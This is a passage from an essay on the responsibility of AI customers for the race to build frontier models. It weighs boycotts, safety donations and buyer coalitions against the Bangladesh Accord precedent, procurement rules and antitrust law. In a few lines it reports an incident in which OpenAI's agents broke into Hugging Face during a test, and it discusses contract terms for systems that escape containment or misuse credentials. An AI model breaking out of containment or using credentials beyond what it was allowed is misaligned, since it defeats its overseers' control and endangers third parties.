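She might also hope to help the more careful company get far enough ahead to slow down. Under its revised policy, Anthropic would consider pausing if it had a significant lead. But it would have to win that lead first, while competitors try to catch up. After Anthropic overtook it in 2026, OpenAI cut its prices and released new models. Alberto welcomes this competition because users benefit and no company is likely to become a monopoly. However, customers who keep switching to the best alternative make the race closer, which would worry someone who fears it, because a developer has less room to be careful when its rivals are only a month behind. If Anthropic did get far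 ahead, she would have to trust one company with a great deal of power.

She may also be wrong about who is careful. Ciriello argues that every large alternative has the same kind of connections that ChatGPT's critics object to. Defence and intelligence agencies use Claude, and Google and Microsoft supply cloud computing to militaries. He is concerned with surveillance and war, but a similar point holds for the race, because the big developers share suppliers and investors. He proposes breaking up the dominant companies, regulating them and building public AI systems. Breaking them up could backfire if it produced more competitors with the same reasons to hurry.

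A better way to keep an assistant without paying for the race would be to use one from a company that trains no leading models. QuitGPT's list included smaller services, such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo, which it recommended mainly for privacy. A service that runs on freely available models need not spend its customers' fees on training better ones, though a company in the race may have trained the models it uses. The service will also often be less capable, which is a drawback for a customer who depends on it for work. Still, she would no longer be paying to have the newest model as soon as it appears.

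### Offsetting a subscription with a donation

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think cancelling wastes a good tool. In online discussions of whether to boycott OpenAI, they have proposed that a customer keep her $20 subscription and give less than $1 a month to AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent disasters. They argue that her fee does very little harm, and that a small gift to safety should outweigh it because safety gets so much less money than building more capable models. The person who suggested the donation amount called it a strong belief and gave no calculation.

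The argument works only if a dollar given to safety reduces the risk by more than twenty times as much as a dollar paid to a developer increases it. The difference in total spending does not show this, because it doesn't measure the effect of an extra dollar. Large donors already pay for the safety projects they think most promising, so a small gift may go to one they turned down. If the field lacks good researchers more than it lacks money, an extra dollar will achieve even less. The argument also assumes that safety research makes the world safer, but work that makes a model more reliable can make it easier to sell.

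A subscription may also do more harm than the fee alone suggests. At Anthropic's May valuation of about $20 for each dollar of annualised revenue, a $240 subscription might add $4,800 to a developer's value. If that added value contributed as much to the race as $4,800 in cash, a gift of $12 a year would have to do 400 times as much good per dollar as the added value did harm to offset it. This is surely too pessimistic, since a higher valuation does not give the developer the same amount of cash, but the result depends heavily on whether one counts the fee or the added value.

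Finally, the donation has to be one she would not otherwise have made. If she already gives $50 a month to safety research, counting $1 of that toward her chatbot does not offset anything.

Offsetting makes more sense for catastrophic risk than for some other harms. A person who eats meat and donates to an animal charity has helped some animals, but not the ones she ate. If an AI catastrophe would kill everybody, an AI buyer's fee endangers the same people that her donation to safety research protects, so she could in principle leave each of them no worse off than if she had done neither. The donation does not offset harm to data workers, because it does not raise their wages.

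Even if the numbers were right, Young would not count the donation as meeting the subscriber's responsibility. Offsetting treats that responsibility as a debt based on the damage she did, which is closer to the liability model. Barry and Macdonald, who defend liability for consumers, could accept offsetting as making up for a contribution to harm. In Young's model, the subscriber's responsibility is to help change how the race works, and her donation would leave developers with the same reasons to hurry. A gift to an organisation that campaigns for new laws would come closer to meeting it, much as union dues support a strike, but other people would still have to do the persuading.

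If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers adopted the proposal and gave $1 a month, they would raise $1.2 billion a year. But someone would have to persuade them, and that would be collective action of the kind Young wanted.

### Using the tools and refusing them

Those who would keep paying also point out that the user loses much more by cancelling than the developer does. A campaigner who uses ChatGPT to write her leaflets in half the time would lose hours by cancelling, while OpenAI would lose a negligible sum. People who study AI's dangers need to know what the latest models can do, and some effective climate campaigners take flights. Young's model gives this argument some support, because organising with other people takes time, and an assistant could free two hours a month for it. But the argument is also very convenient for customers, since nearly all of them think their work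 is useful and few would spend the saved time on campaigning. A subscriber who made the argument honestly would keep the tool for work that matters, not for entertainment, and spend some of the saved hours organising.

The case for refusing does not depend much on money. People may doubt someone who says the AI race could kill everyone but pays for it every month. Many animal rights campaigners avoid meat partly because people take them more seriously when they live by what they say. Turning down a popular product also starts conversations, since friends and colleagues ask why. For a developer to learn the reason, the person refusing has to explain it. When Stephen cancelled, OpenAI asked what it could have done to keep him, and he told it not to support "the fascist regime". An AI buyer could answer the same question by saying that she would have stayed with a company that tested its models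 for longer.

As a matter of integrity, a person may also not want to pay for something she believes is reckless, whether or not her refusal changes anything, just as she might decline to invest in a tobacco company whose shares someone else will buy. Ciriello thinks cancelling mostly offers a fleeting feeling of moral superiority and shifts attention from institutions to individual lifestyles. That is a fair warning to anyone who cancels and thinks she has done enough, but it does not show that a buyer should keep paying for something she thinks is wrong. She can cancel and also campaign for the laws Ciriello wants.

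If she refuses for reasons of integrity, she has to decide whether to use the free version. Using it may still help the developer, even though it takes up computing power and brings in no fee. She would be one of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI cites as a sign of its success, and her conversations might help it improve its models. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI introduced advertising on ChatGPT in 2026 and expects the ads to improve its margins, so her attention may now be worth something to the company too.

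## What buyers can do together

Young thought a buyer could not meet her responsibility alone, because no single participant controls the institutions and habits that have to change. But people sometimes change an industry without speaking to one another. Nobody organised the customers whose disappointment with GPT-6.2 held OpenAI's sales flat in October and November 2026, yet they probably hurt the company more than the boycott did. Each of them wanted a better model for herself, and a company can learn that from its sales. A subscriber who wants slower and safer development, however, has much less reason to ask for it alone, because everyone would share the benefit and her request would hardly affect the result. This is a stronger reason for collective action than Young's example of the lone shopper.

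Young thinks responsibility requires acting with others in public, so a bank that quietly negotiated good safety terms for itself alone would not have met its responsibility. It would come closer if it published the terms and invited other customers to demand them too.

### Cities and universities as customers

Anti-sweatshop campaigners asked city governments and universities to take responsibility for how the clothing they bought or sold was made. Young notes that in April 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy clothing for its staff only from manufacturers that met several labour conditions.

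Under a purchasing code like Milwaukee's, one public vote governs every later order. A resident who can't find out who sewed a park ranger's shirt can ask her councillor to make the city find out. Young cites the ordinance as an example of what the movement asked for, but doesn't claim that it improved any factory. One city's uniforms are a tiny part of the clothing trade, so the effect of such a code depends on other cities copying it. It also depends on somebody visiting the factories.

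A council could adopt a similar code for AI and buy only from developers that let in outside auditors, but it would have fewer sellers to choose from. Observer's *The New Front Line of A.I. Governance Is Procurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models, and that dominant providers can set terms without negotiating. If none of the three met the council's conditions, it would have to drop the conditions, buy from a smaller company or do without.

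### What activism did for wages in Indonesia

In the early 1990s Indonesia's textile, clothing and footwear factories paid some of the lowest wages in the country. Harrison and Scorse (*Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, 2005) tested whether the campaigns against Nike, Reebok and Adidas raised those wages. They used a compulsory government survey that covered almost every manufacturing firm, about 13,000 in 1990. They identified the districts where activists and reporters had concentrated on the three brands' suppliers, then compared foreign-owned and exporting plants there with similar plants elsewhere. Their data stop in 1996 because the 1997 currency crisis would have made it impossible to separate the campaigns' effects from its own.

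Between 1990 and 1996 unskilled workers' real wages rose 20 to 25 per cent more at the targeted plants. Skilled workers' wages showed no such effect, as one would expect if campaigns about the poorest workers caused the difference. In the same period the government more than doubled the real minimum wage, partly because the United States had threatened to withdraw trade privileges. Harrison and Scorse estimate that the increase reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points, but they found no comparable loss from the campaigns. Labour made up less than 5 per cent of the price of a Nike shoe, so the company could afford higher wages, and demand for its shoes was growing.

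Their other papers report more of the downsides. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, found that targeted plants were more likely to close, but that the surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the lost jobs. They thought activism had probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), reports lower investment, falling profits and more closures among smaller plants, but still no significant effect on employment.

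For AI, this evidence applies best to data workers. They too start from very low pay, and the companies at the top of the chain are famous. Harrison and Scorse doubted that campaigns would work as well in industries with thin margins and no well-known brands. That may describe the contractors who hire data workers, but not the developers who pay the contractors. If AI buyers asked developers to guarantee a minimum wage throughout their supply chains, they would have a fair precedent. The Indonesian results are much weaker evidence that buyers could help prevent a catastrophe, because efforts to prevent one are harder to verify than a wage, which anyone can check against a payslip.

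### The Bangladesh Accord

The closest example of buyers acting together against a deadly danger also comes from the clothing industry. Five factories in the Rana Plaza building made clothes for brands that included Walmart, Primark and the owner of Zara. The building's collapse in April 2013 killed 1,138 workers and injured more than 2,000. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) reports that nearly all the brands had standards for their suppliers and said they inspected the factories regularly. None had found or corrected the building's structural flaws.

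In 2010 a fire at the That's It Sportswear factory killed 29 people who sewed clothes for Gap and other companies. Labour groups and a global union federation then drafted a programme that would legally bind brands to find and fix dangers at their suppliers. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, signed after ABC News exposed how little it knew about its own supply chain, and the German retailer Tchibo also signed. Gap negotiated for months but refused to sign because it did not want binding commitments. No other company joined until Rana Plaza collapsed, when about 40 signed a modified version within weeks.

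The agreement they signed, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), ran for five years. Companies and unions had equal numbers on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory at the same time. The inspector had to publish a report on each factory within six weeks. The brands had to make factories complete any necessary repairs by a deadline and stop buying from those that refused. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

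Each brand also helped pay for the programme, in proportion to how much it bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The brands agreed to negotiate prices that let factories afford the repairs, or to help with loans or direct payments. They also agreed to keep their orders from their main suppliers as large as before for at least two years, provided that the business stayed viable and the factory met its obligations.

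By October 2018, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights, factories had fixed 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections, and more than 470 factories had fixed everything. But hundreds were months late with critical repairs, and some brands had not provided money for expensive ones. The agreement has lasted, though. According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, it included 220 brands by July 2015 and 300 by September 2026, when there was also a programme in Pakistan.

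Workers did not gain in every way. The economists Bossavie, Cho and Heath, writing on VoxEU, compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries between 2003 and 2016. Working conditions improved after Rana Plaza, but women's wages went from 20 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been in 2013 to 25 per cent lower by 2016. Women were also 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. Their full study, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (2020), covers everything that changed after the disaster, including a higher minimum wage, so it doesn't isolate the Accord's effect. But it suggests that a company under pressure to improve one thing may cut back on another. An AI developer could likewise fund the audits its customers demand by cutting safety research that they never ask about.

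### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of the Accord for AI may be the brands' promise to keep ordering. Developers hurry partly because customers usually punish them for being late. A group of AI buyers could promise to stay with a developer for six months if it delays a model because an outside evaluator has found a problem. The buyers would have to put up with an older model, but the developer would lose less by being careful. The evaluator would have to confirm the reason for the delay, or developers could claim that any late release was held back for safety.

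AI buyers could also pay for inspections together, as the brands did under the Accord. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, and raises concerns about auditors who depend on the companies they examine. Customers could reduce that dependence by paying the auditors themselves. If 200 firms each paid the Accord's maximum of $500,000 a year, they would raise $100 million annually.

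AI buyers have much less power over their suppliers than clothing brands do. A clothing brand can have thousands of small suppliers and drop any one of them, while an AI buyer may have three serious candidates, each much larger than itself. The Accord required only limited inspections of a factory where a brand placed less than a tenth of the orders, and hardly any AI buyer provides a tenth of a developer's revenue.

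Inspectors in Bangladesh could also rely on long-established engineering standards for fire exits, wiring and the load a floor can bear. AI has no equivalent standards yet. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and say that the two most rigorous are not yet feasible. Even a perfect inspection of one AI developer would be less reassuring than a perfect inspection of one factory. A factory collapse kills the people in and around that factory, so inspecting it protects them, but any single AI developer might endanger everybody, including people who deal only with an inspected one.

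The clothing brands acted together only after more than a thousand people had died. Fires and collapses had been killing Bangladeshi garment workers for years, and a binding agreement was ready to sign, but only two brands had signed it. AI buyers who want to prevent a catastrophe would have to join an agreement at that early stage, because there might be no later chance. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a warning to them, but it killed nobody, so it is easier to ignore than the fire at That's It Sportswear.

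### What AI contracts could require

Most AI buyers currently bargain over other things. Mondaq's *AI In Commercial Contracts, Part One* says the most heavily negotiated point is often whether the seller may train its models on the customer's data. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) urges firms to insist on proof that a product works and on a way out if it doesn't. She concludes that a contract "only compensates you after the damage is done," citing a database supplier that stopped writing software for a type of server in 2011. Its customers had contracts but no alternative.

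Compensation would be worth even less after an AI catastrophe. Kohel, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, notes that sellers routinely limit their liability to twelve months of fees, so a firm with a $10 million contract could recover at most $10 million. He advises customers to seek a higher limit for failures to contain an AI system. But for the worst harms, customers need terms that take effect before any damage occurs.

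Of the terms buyers could ask for together, independent evaluation has the clearest model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every leading developer accept at least their first level of audit, which they describe as the peak of current practice. They say the most advanced developers should soon move to the second level, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An audit of only the products on sale would not have covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so a buyer would need a new review after each major change.

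Kohel, a lawyer advising clients on what to ask for, also suggests that a seller should have to tell customers within 24 to 48 hours if a system escapes its containment or misuses credentials. He does not say that any developer has agreed to this. The subscriber has to rely on the news to learn about such incidents.

A right to leave would give a buyer some protection when a developer changes its policies. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends a right to end the contract if a system becomes legally "high-risk" after the customer has signed. Buyers who worry about the AI race could ask for the same right if the developer weakens its published safety rules. A customer with that clause could have left Anthropic in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. That customer might not have found a better developer, but if many customers had such clauses, a developer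 would have to consider how much business it would lose by weakening its policy.

Buyers could write these terms into a joint standard so that each firm doesn't need its own AI specialists. Developers would also find it easier to answer one set of questions than 200. The standard could be a model contract that any customer may use, with no agreement to boycott sellers who refuse it. This would put less pressure on developers than a boycott but would be much easier to set up, and a small software firm could copy the clauses without paying a lawyer to draft them.

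Customers should be careful about what they offer in return for better safety terms. In TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know going into AI vendor negotiations*, several executives and lawyers say that buyers' bargaining power comes largely from data that the seller wants for improving its models. A bank that traded its data for better safety terms would be helping to train the seller's next model. Competing bids, which the article also recommends, don't have that drawback.

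### A coalition of 200 firms

No group of AI buyers seems to have set joint safety conditions yet. MeriTalk reports that a coalition wrote to the Trump administration on 30 July 2026 to ask for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but its members were policy, safety and research organisations.

If 200 firms with contracts of $10 million a year formed such a group, they would spend $2 billion a year between them, or about 3 per cent of a $70 billion run rate and 5 per cent of a $40 billion one. That is a little more than the average spending of one of Anthropic's five largest customers. But Anthropic had only about 250 customers at the $10 million level, so the group could not realistically draw all its members from one developer. If the firms were spread evenly among three developers, each developer would have about $670 million at stake, or roughly 1 to 1.7 per cent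 of the same run rates.

The threat also depends on how fast the developer is growing. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $47 billion in May to $81 billion at the end of October, an increase of $6 billion to $7 billion a month. At that pace it would replace the group's $2 billion in about ten days. OpenAI's run rate stayed at $50 billion that autumn, and a fall to $48 billion would worry investors who were already impatient. The group would therefore have the most influence over a developer whose sales had stalled, which is also when the developer has the strongest reason to rush out a better model.

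The table gives a rough judgement of what $2 billion could win from one developer, with the nearest equivalent in the Accord.

| Term | Nearest equivalent in the Accord | Cost to the developer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents within 48 hours | The inspector had to report severe and imminent danger immediately. | Mostly embarrassment | The group would probably win it. |
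| Yearly independent audit with a public summary | Independent inspections with public reports | Staff time and access to secrets | The group might win a basic audit, especially if it paid. |
| Right to leave without penalty if safety rules weaken | Brands had to leave factories that refused repairs. | Less certain income from long contracts | A developer short of customers might agree. |
| No release until auditors have finished | Mandatory deadlines for repairs | Possible loss of other customers to rivals | The group could not force this, but a promise to stay might help. |

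The first three terms would improve safety or information without slowing the race much. Only the last would directly change how quickly a developer releases models, and it might not affect how quickly the developer trains them. To influence training, buyers would need auditors to examine models before the developer uses them internally, which is a lot to ask when they provide 3 per cent of the revenue.

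The group could still help establish a norm. Anthropic had already committed to having outside evaluators inside the company, and a contract would give the power to enforce that promise to people with a reason to use it. Once the developer had built a system for auditing and reporting to 200 customers, extending it to the rest would be fairly cheap. The Accord grew from about 40 brands to 220 in a little over two years, though the Rana Plaza disaster helped it recruit them.

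Members could agree that the terms take effect only when 200 firms have joined, so that the first to sign is not bound alone. A bank could then sign without fearing that its competitors would go on buying freely while it risked its access to the best models. The bank would still have to trust the others not to leave as soon as a better model came out.

### Public purchasing and law

Governments can attach conditions to much larger purchases. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls government procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers write auditing requirements into procurement, with the strictest for areas such as health and defence.

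The US government already sets conditions in its AI contracts, though for other purposes. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write AI contracts that protect government data and make it easier to change supplier. In July President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A seller that loses its contract for not complying has to pay for shutting the system down. The budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A later government could use the same kind of clause against a developer that weakened its safeguards.

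A law would go further than any contract because it would also cover the customers who never joined. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young describes the usual argument for state-enforced labour standards, that they protect decent employers from being undersold by less scrupulous ones. Likewise, a developer that accepts expensive audits is safer if its competitors have to accept them too. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement for AI developers, and California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. AI buyers could press other governments to require at least as much.

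If a developer tells lawmakers that audits would hold up products its customers need, a group of those customers can testify that they would accept the delay. AI buyers could also support the supervisory body that Brundage and colleagues propose. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, and it could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. The student could take part as easily as the bank, since she has a vote and a representative to write to, and she would lose nothing if her developer objected.

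### Obstacles to a coalition

Some of the most powerful customers want fewer limits. The contract in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was worth as much as those of 20 members of the imagined group combined. Private firms may also want the opposite of the group's terms. A software company whose product depends on the latest model would probably pay more for early access than for an audit. If the group demands caution and bigger buyers reward speed, a developer will do better by refusing the group's demands.

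Competition law is a less obvious problem. Competing companies can't simply agree on which suppliers to avoid, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that it protected public safety. Buying together is usually lawful when the group is small. Under European Commission guidelines, it is unlikely to cause concern if the members' combined share is at most 15 per cent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The group, with 3 to 5 per cent of one developer's sales, should be well within the first limit, but it could exceed the second if it included all the large banks in one country.

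The antitrust risk rises if a group of buyers asks several developers to slow down together, because the group could then look like the go-between for an agreement among them. A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, concerns an alleged pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an analysis by ChatGPT, according to which the claim is weakest on whether consumers have already suffered measurable harm. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Buyers would be safer if they dealt with each developer separately and took proposals for an industry-wide slowdown to governments, since US law generally protects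 competitors who lobby together.

The group might also win its terms but get only paperwork, as the clothing brands did with their own standards before Rana Plaza. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A bank's purchasing department could easily reward this, because a certificate protects its staff from criticism whether or not the model is safe. The Accord guarded against it by publishing inspection reports and letting workers complain in confidence. An AI agreement would need a similar channel for developers' staff, who may know a test was inadequate long before any auditor does.

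Developers abroad may take the business. If American developers accepted costly conditions, some customers might switch to cheaper models from foreign companies that had not accepted them, much as Harrison and Scorse found that some factories probably left Indonesia. A buyers' agreement has an advantage over a national law because its members can require the same terms from suppliers in any country, as the clothing brands later did when they extended their programme to Pakistan. But the agreement gives buyers no leverage over a developer that relies on state funding or domestic customers, and a military that feared a foreign rival would not slow down because 200 firms had asked its suppliers to.
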